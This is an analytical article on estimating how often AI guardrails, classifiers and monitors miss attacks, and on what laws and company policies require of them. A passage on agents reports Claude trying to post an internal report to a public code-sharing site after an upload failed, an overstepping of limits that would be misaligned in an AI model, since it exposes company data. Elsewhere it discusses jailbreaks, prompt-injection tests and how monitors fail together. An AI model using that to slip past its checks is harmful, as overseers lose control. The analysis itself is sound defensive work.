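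The slower check adds misses, even though the intervals for the two settings overlap. Both settings were tested on the same 52 actions, and the slower check can only release actions that the filter flagged. It wrongly released about five, so the share of overeager actions it adds to the misses has an interval of roughly 4% to 21%.

The false-alarm rate is much more precise because harmless actions are easy to collect. Measuring the 17% miss rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,350 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, finding that many would require labeling about 1.35 million actions.

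A large test can also amount to a small sample if it repeats the same few commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, which gives an interval of 9% to 13% if all the commands were different. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only 20, the result would be weak evidence about other dangerous commands. The 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks has no published count, so an interval can't be calculated.

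### What 720 failed injections can show

None of the 720 injection attempts against auto mode succeeded, so the zero-miss rule gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. This bound assumes that the attempts were independent, but Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If each scenario always had the same outcome, the nine repeats would add no information, and the bound would be 3 / 72, or about 4%.

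The truth is probably somewhere between these. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario and k is the number of attempts at each, then n attempts are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 720 attempts are worth about 131, and the bound is about 2.3%. A test without any successes can't reveal ρ. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol could give a rough idea of it, but Anthropic doesn't break them down by scenario.

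The bound near 4% is the safer one for estimating what share of new scenarios might contain an attack that works reliably. Repeated attempts at the same scenario mainly help rule out attacks that work only sometimes. Even after ten failed attempts at one scenario, an attack could still succeed there up to 26% of the time.

The same 72 scenarios failed against three Claude models. Combining the results gives 2,160 attempts and a bound of 0.14%, but the attempts still cover only 72 scenarios, and an attack that fails against one Claude model may well fail against the others.

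The test also can't show how much auto mode's protections helped. The success rate measured without them was 0.09%, and at that rate 2,160 independent attempts would still have a 14% chance of producing no successes.

### Comparing counts of vulnerabilities

The Constitutional Classifiers tests had hundreds of thousands of queries, but the number of vulnerabilities found matters more for precision than the number of queries. For the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, treating the discoveries as random events gives these intervals:

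| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The exchange classifier's discovery rate was less than half that of the first-generation system, but its uncertainty interval contains the first-generation system's entire interval. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, testers would still get a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. They would need roughly 2.2 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

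There is stronger evidence that the newer systems are better as a group. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, a result that would occur only about 4% of the time if the newer systems were as vulnerable as the first-generation system. All these calculations assume that queries are independent, but one skilled tester can find several related vulnerabilities. The difference may also partly reflect the underlying models, since the first-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

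### Errors in the labels

Someone also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and developers often leave this to a language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how the grader's mistakes bias the result. Let r be the true attack success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

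r × s + (1 − r) × f

If r is 0.1%, s is 90% and f is 1%, the measured rate is about 1.09%, almost eleven times the true one. If the developer knows s and f, it can correct for this with

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

But the developer has to estimate s and f from cases that people have labelled. If the grader wrongly counts ten of 1,000 failed attacks as successes, f could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The corrected success rate in the example could then be between zero and about 0.6%, so the developer still couldn't claim a rate of 0.1%.

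*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a formal test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small set of cases, the grader labels a large one, and the test subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in s, f and the measured rate. One illustration uses a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. The method can work better than testing on the human labels alone if the grader is good enough.

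It works much less well for very low limits. With a limit of 0.1%, 100 human labels and the grader from the example, a guardrail would need a measured rate below zero to pass, which is impossible. Even with unlimited machine-graded cases, a guardrail that stopped every attack would need about 34,000 human-labelled failures for an even chance of passing. Having people grade all 2,995 attacks in a zero-miss test would take less work.

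Automatic judges can do much worse on attacks than on ordinary answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels, across five types of attack and four models, and found that the judges often did little better than chance. People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, so these were probably harder cases than average. For the same reason, the study can't show how many successful attacks that first judge missed.

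The study also found that some attacks had inflated success rates because they exploited the judge's mistakes. One attack tried each question up to 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, 10,000 harmless answers will almost certainly produce at least one false success.

A grader that overlooks successful attacks makes the miss rate look lower than it is. If it recognises only half of them, a test of n attacks with no recorded successes gives an upper bound of about 6 / n instead of 3 / n.

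Classification mistakes can also make a real difference between two systems look smaller. In Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, a model found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. If the model detected 90% of real cases and wrongly reported such harm in 2% of the other sessions, the true rates would be about 4.9% and 0.5%.

Human labels have errors too. The six disputed labels in the April stress test of auto mode hardly affected its miss rate of 81%, but an error rate of six in 50 would make a claimed miss rate of 0.1% meaningless.

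### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer might test a thousand queries before release and receive a billion afterward. If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries would probably find none, but the chance of at least one in 100,000 queries is 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict some of these failures. The method is to estimate how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't when tried once, and look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

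1. Estimate the probability p for each query, by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

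On such a line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance:

| Queries | −ln p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | about 5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | about 13% |

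When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for noticing a danger in advance, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

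The researchers tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, although other wordings could be just as dangerous. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same mix as those in the test. They suggest that developers update the forecast with real queries during deployment.

Other methods make rare failures easier to sample. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which researchers sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps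 the original model but devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

These methods could help estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes as infeasible for ordinary sampling. But the paper warns that methods which search for a triggering input often find none for the rarest failures, and so estimate the probability as zero. A developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence of safety.

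### Why testing alone can't show ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They showed that if a program has run for time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

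t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If software runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it would need to be tested for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Someone who tests it for only 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million hours must have been almost that confident before the test began.

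A guardrail is like a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which is needed only when something dangerous happens. Engineers state the reliability of such systems as a probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to a miss rate. In one of the earlier examples, keeping the risk tolerable required a guardrail to miss only one attempt in 100 million. Showing this by testing would take about 300 million attacks without a miss.

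Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier products, could make up for limited testing. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes in a row would still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure.

Developers can also combine several systems, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Two guardrails that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent. But independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a developer has to test the combination. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less closely related than scores from two separate classifiers. This makes the probe a better addition to a classifier than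 a second classifier would be, but it doesn't justify multiplying the miss rates.

Repairs help less over time, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. A repair can also introduce new faults, so earlier tests are only partial evidence about the repaired version. For example, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo's tests, and the new version missed a few attacks that the earlier one had caught.

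Littlewood and Strigini's main advice was to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on software being ultra-reliable. UK nuclear guidelines at the time didn't allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they stressed that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, because what a developer can show depends on the system and the evidence. They added that faster computers had made long tests easier to run, so doubt about whether a test could correctly recognise a failure had become more important. The same doubt applies when developers use one language model to grade thousands of attacks on another.

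### Before tightening a threshold

A developer or regulator doesn't need a precise miss rate to decide whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile. They do need four estimates, with intervals where possible:

- *Attack volume.* How many serious attempts does the guardrail face? A random sample of traffic, including cases it didn't flag, gives at least an upper bound. If reviewers find no attacks in 10,000 random cases, the base rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.
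- *Severity.* How much harm would the additional missed attacks do? Past incidents help here. Anthropic's session study used a scale from 0, for a fully reversible change to local files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.
- *The gain in detection.* How many more attacks does the new setting catch? The developer should run both settings on the same harmful cases. If the stricter one catches 10 more out of 1,000, the gain is between about 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points.
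- *The added false alarms.* How many more harmless cases does the new setting flag? The developer can run it on live traffic without letting it block anything, then have people check a sample of the new flags.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as assumed earlier, using auto mode's fast filter without the slower check would cause roughly 780 false alarms for each additional dangerous action stopped. The gain in detection is uncertain (4 to 21 percentage points), so the figure could be anywhere from about 390 to 1,930. At ten seconds per false alarm, that is between one and five and a half hours of lost time.

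A company whose typical incident takes two days to repair should probably accept spending that time, while one whose typical incident takes ten minutes should not. But if only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the time rises to between 11 and 54 hours, and even the first company may do better to keep the slower check. Counting the dangerous actions in its own logs would probably help that company more than getting a more precise miss rate from Anthropic.

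## What happens after an attack is missed

An attack that gets past a classifier doesn't always cause harm. A reviewer may notice the attacker's account a week later, or a company may restore deleted files from a backup. If a classifier misses a share m of attacks, and other measures stop or undo a share s of those in time, the share of attacks that end in harm is

m × (1 − s)

Suppose a developer wants at most 0.1% of attacks to succeed. Its classifier can miss up to 1% of attacks if the developer can stop 90% of the missed ones later, but only 0.1% if the developer can't stop any of them.

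### Layers that miss the same attacks

The chance that an attack gets past two safeguards is the first one's miss rate multiplied by the second one's miss rate on the attacks the first one missed. Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the same answer only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second safeguard does as well on attacks the first one missed as on any others.

Two safeguards' misses are not independent if some attacks are harder for both to recognise. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard, and that each safeguard misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 50% of hard ones, independently within each group. Each then misses 5.9% of all attacks. If their misses were independent overall, 0.35% of attacks would get past both. In fact 2.5% would, about seven times as many, and nearly all of those would be hard attacks. An attacker who learns to produce only hard attacks would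 get past both safeguards 25% of the time.

In an experiment, Anthropic showed 1,053 dangerous commands to both paid testers and auto mode's classifier. The classifier alone blocked 800, the testers alone refused 6, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Commands missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Classifier alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Both, if their misses were independent | about 100 | 9.5% |
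| Both, as measured | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the commands were all different, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Some dangerous commands are probably hard for both people and classifiers to recognize.

Even if these testers had erred independently, they wouldn't have been much more useful, because they approved most of the commands. By contrast, a second classifier with the same 11% miss rate and independent errors would have cut the combined miss rate to 1.2%.

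Safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same component. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking classifiers for biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. It also switched off the logging that would have let someone find a missed attack later. The setting stayed on for eleven months. Multiplying the miss rates of the classifier and the later review would have been meaningless for that traffic, because neither was running.

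### Finding misuse after the reply

A check that runs after the model has replied can reveal an attacker who is still at work, though it can't prevent that reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude run such a check. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. This adds little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the increase at under 2%.

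On Claude Fable 5, with 1% false alarms, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800 of them. Self-assessment would flag 624 of those 800. Its true detection rate would be between 62%, if it caught none of the other 200, and 82%, if it caught all of them. If the stronger classifier found only 500, the range would be 39% to 89%.

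The lower end is more plausible if both systems have the same blind spots. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write these assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can't recognise kinds of harm that the stronger model misses. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) argues that self-assessment relies on the model an attacker has just fooled to recognise the attack a moment later. A separate moderation model may understand less, but whatever persuaded Claude to cooperate hasn't influenced it. Anthropic could test this by measuring the detection rate only on conversations in which Claude gave harmful help, where a later check is most needed.

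Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. In one case described by 凤凰网, it revealed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. But the business customer must have been doing harm for a long time, or very quickly, before it was detected.

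Every night, Anthropic groups the flags from self-assessment by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety staff. It doesn't use self-assessment to block replies. When tested as a real-time filter, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed them what to change.

Grouping flags by customer helps separate misuse from false alarms. On the invented chat service, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100,000 false flags among 10 million exchanges, too many for people to read. But if an ordinary customer has 20 conversations a day and false alarms are independent, the chance of three or more false flags in a day is about 0.1%. Someone who has 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three flags. In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a security researcher's work may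 trigger them all day. To reduce these, Anthropic can tell the system which work a customer has permission to do. An attacker could stay below three flags a day by using several accounts or working slowly.

A later check is only useful if someone can act on what it finds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had given less priority to offline monitoring for biological and chemical weapons because it hadn't found such monitoring actionable enough. Later checks also need records, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November Anthropic began a public test of a tool that looks for such misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

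### Bans, bounties and patches

A developer that notices an attack can remove the attacker, fix the weakness, or both. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return.

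The same developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might spend. It adds every jailbreak it learns about to the training data for its model and classifiers, which it updates every 24 hours.

Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month have been looking for one since May 2025. It also hires companies to search hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic argues that the bounty makes a secret trade in jailbreaks harder to sustain, because any buyer could report the method and collect the money. Fixing a known jailbreak may block others that nobody has reported, since many exploit overlapping weaknesses.

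Repairs have taken longer than Clymer's 24 hours. By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it knew about, though more slowly than it had hoped. After shutting down Fable 5 in June, Anthropic took 18 days to announce the classifier that blocks the reported bypass. It has since promised to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

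How long a jailbreak takes to fix matters as much as how often people find new ones. If a new one appears every 60 days and takes 6 days to fix, attackers have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. If it takes 18 days, that rises to 30%. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. By February, it knew of no public ones since the previous May. Neither the prediction nor the result covers private jailbreaks.

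A jailbreak also keeps working for as long as the developer doesn't know about it. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key giving them unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological misuse. Noticing the problem a week earlier would have reduced the exposure far more than cutting the response from 90 minutes to 10.

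### A simulated collapse of the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how quickly a developer needs to respond. The simulation builds on their model of how much risk an assistant adds.

1. Novices begin harmful projects at random times, with the safeguards working.
2. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and the assistant becomes as helpful as an unguarded one.
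3. Novices who have already started keep their progress and advance faster from then on.
4. After many runs, the researchers plot how the rate of successful attacks changes over time.

In the example, risk took three months to cross the tolerable limit after the jailbreak appeared, because novices need a long time to complete these projects even with full help. A developer that improves its safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore stay below the limit.

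The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and the researchers call the one-month response time arbitrary. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to start projects. If it did, the danger would come sooner.

The three months include the time before the developer discovers the jailbreak. A developer that takes ten weeks to discover it and another month to respond would be too late, at about 14 weeks. If the developer finds it through its own bounty programme on the first day, a one-month response leaves two months to spare. The simulation therefore supports a one-month response only if the developer detects the jailbreak quickly.

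Patching a jailbreak doesn't take back the answers that attackers already have. Someone who used it for three weeks keeps the progress they made, and may be able to finish the work without the assistant.

### Slow projects and single actions

When a harm takes weeks to carry out, the developer has many chances to catch an attacker the classifier missed. Suppose an attacker needs 20 weeks of help and the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each week. The developer would then catch 88% of missed attackers before they finished, so the classifier could miss about 0.8% of attackers and still keep the share who succeed below 0.1%. This again assumes independence, here between weeks, but an attacker whose requests look harmless in the first week may look harmless in all 20.

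Anthropic expects non-experts who want to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but admits it isn't sure. It is less confident that its safeguards would reduce the risk enough if someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes this possibility more seriously, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two steps. Account bans and a one-month response would do little against that attacker, so the classifier's miss rate would have to be much lower.

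An agent can cause harm within seconds of a miss. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, but if it hadn't, an employee could have deleted the page a minute later and still not removed any copies that strangers had made. Deleting the wrong files is easier to reverse if a backup exists, because the company loses only some time and perhaps the latest changes.

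The same classifier can therefore be reliable enough for one action and not for another. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even when the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier also receives information about what the user would lose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly separates reversible from irreversible threats when it assesses harm caused by the company's own models.

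A company can also limit what its agents can do, or make more of their mistakes reversible, for instance by keeping backups that the agents can't delete. A 17% miss rate on careless deletions may be tolerable if the company can restore a database in ten minutes, but the same rate would be far too high for payments that nobody can reverse.

### Attacks that nobody noticed

Developers sometimes point out that they know of no serious misuse of a model. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they would be to notice. If successful misuse happens λ times a year on average, and the developer notices each case with probability d, the chance of noticing none in a year is

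e^(−λd)

If λ cases are expected a year and the developer notices a fraction d of them, the chance of a year without a known case falls below 5% when λ is above about 3 / d. Such a year is therefore good evidence of fewer than about three cases a year if the developer notices all of them, fewer than 30 if it notices one in ten, and fewer than 300 if it notices one in a hundred.

A lack of detected incidents can even suggest that the monitoring is broken. If a developer had good reason to expect ten cases a year and believed it would notice half of them, the chance of noticing none would be under 1%. A developer that does notice none has probably either overestimated the number of attackers or failed to detect them. The platforms with the disabled classifiers raised no alarms for eleven months because nothing was running that could raise them.

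The developer therefore needs an estimate of d. One method comes from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. In Anthropic's experiment, the two samples are the commands that the classifier blocked and those that testers refused. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 96%. If it blocked 96% of all dangerous commands, its 937 blocks would imply about 978 in total, of which about 35 got past both the classifier and the testers. The true number was 110. The estimate was about a third of that because the method assumes that the classifier's misses and the testers' misses are independent.

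The true number is known only because the researchers planted every command. A developer could measure d the same way, by having a red team misuse the system without warning the people who monitor it. If the monitors notice a quarter of the planted cases and have found five real ones, a reasonable estimate is 20 real cases, including 15 that nobody noticed. The estimate should be higher if real attackers hide better than the red team.

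Published reports of misuse can't replace this kind of test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The safeguards on those models may have worked, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and attackers who got past its classifiers may also have been harder to detect. The report covers the most notable cases the company found, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse.

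Anthropic's investigators had found no universal jailbreaks in private online spaces by February, but the company said it was hard to know whether none existed or the investigators hadn't got into the right places. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, but doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find.

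After discovering that the classifiers had been off for eleven months, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in that time, which covered 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people hired to carry out test attacks. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence against obvious misuse, but it depends on what Sonnet 5 could recognise. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't settle the matter, because even 3,000 harmless exchanges in a row would be consistent with about 133,000 harmful ones overall.

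The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks this gap is very unlikely to have increased the real risk, but that finding it suggests other unknown gaps are more likely than the company had thought. Anthropic therefore raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low". A developer that estimates risk numerically could do the same by adding a term for unknown gaps. For example, a 5% chance that some undiscovered fault leaves a tenth of all attacks unchecked adds 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percentage points, to the expected miss rate. If the classifier itself misses 0.1% of attacks, looking for such faults would reduce the risk more than any further improvement to the classifier.

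## What laws, standards and company policies demand

The European Union, California and the White House all want AI companies to control the risk that someone will misuse their models, but none has set a maximum miss rate for guardrails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't set one in their 2025 safety frameworks either, but xAI, which makes Grok, did.

The main requirements come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California law called SB 53, an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and the frameworks that companies write for themselves.

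| Requirement | Key standard | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Described robustness and a duty to justify |
| SB 53 | A public account of how the company reduces catastrophic risks | Duty to explain |
| White House accord | Internal controls, checked by an outside auditor | Duty to check |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | Described robustness |
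| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Described level of risk |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A safety case that a company governance body finds adequate | Duty to justify |
| xAI (August 2025) | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Number |

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, including help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can choose another way, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

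The code gives jailbreaking as an example of adversarial pressure, but it doesn't specify how many jailbreaks may succeed. It lists filtering of inputs and outputs as one of eight possible safeguards, so a company could in principle comply without a guardrail. Each company works out for itself what "sufficiently robust" means:

1. It defines tiers for each risk, based mainly on what the model can do, and describes the safeguards that each tier would need.
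2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate".
3. It adds a safety margin, partly to allow for people getting round the safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.
5. It sends its reasons to the EU's AI Office, along with the limitations of its safeguards and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

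AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that, under the code, companies set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance. They must still give the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to understanding the risk, so a company that has measured its guardrail's miss rate would probably have to report it. The code also treats sample size and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation, so officials have grounds to question a claim based on 50 test cases.

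The code is much more specific about people who might steal a model than about people who might jailbreak one. It describes a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft, so an official can ask whether a company's security would stop that group. It gives no comparable budget or team size for jailbreakers, so two companies could test against very different attackers and both call their guardrails sufficiently robust.

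### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework describing how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). They must also be more open about how they define risk thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations" (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025).

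The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each company decide how often a safeguard may fail to prevent one.

SB 53 may discourage companies from setting a numerical threshold, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It would be much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to miss fewer than 1% of attacks than a promise of "robust safeguards".

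The White House accord relies more on outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks whether they work as intended, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since accepted deadlines. Each will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

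The January standards could include a miss rate, but they are internal, so one company might choose 1% and another 20%. If a company's standard allows 20%, an auditor could confirm that a classifier missing 17% of dangerous actions is working as intended, without considering whether 20% is safe.

US prosecutors may also examine a company's safeguards. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that prosecutors have new guidance for assessing the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. The guidance emphasises monitoring, independent testing and controls on agents.

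### What companies require of themselves

The thresholds in company frameworks mostly concern what a model can do. In a comparison of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a model that reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking ability. The company responded by testing more often and introducing safeguards sooner, but the threshold did not limit how many attacks those safeguards could miss.

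The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy described the attacker in the most detail. Red-teaming had to show that people with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. This standard combines two of the views set out earlier by discounting isolated successes and comparing the model with the alternatives. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, which describe the overall risk in words such as "very low" or "low".

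Other companies' frameworks are less specific. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's framework did not prescribe a fixed set of safeguards, and that xAI's mentioned input and output filters only in general terms.

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is at least easy to check. But it allows a miss rate of up to 5%, which is the same as the 95% detection that Willison called a failing grade. xAI also chooses the restricted requests that it uses for the test. Of the four models that FAR.AI tested, xAI's Grok 4.5 was also the cheapest to jailbreak. That doesn't prove that Grok 4.5 exceeded the limit, because FAR.AI used different requests and actively searched for jailbreaks. It does suggest that a company can set a numerical limit and still have weak safeguards.

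A vague standard can also lead a company to withhold a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Alyssa Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the company's own safety standard. However, outsiders can't easily predict how a company will apply such a standard to its next model.

### The miss rates that companies publish

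OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published figures that work as miss rates, even though no regulator required a particular result:

| System | Share missed | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 1.3% | Unsafe biology conversations from about 1,000 hours of red-teaming |
| xAI's input filter for Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 3% for biology, 0% for chemistry | xAI's own restricted requests |
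| Anthropic's auto mode (March 2026) | 17% | 52 real overeager actions |
| OpenAI's reviewer for Codex (2026) | 9.7% | Artificial overeager actions |
| Anthropic's auto mode (August 2026) | 11% | 1,053 planted commands |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 8.5% | OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests |

The first two figures come from system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. The auto mode and Codex figures come from separate articles about those products.

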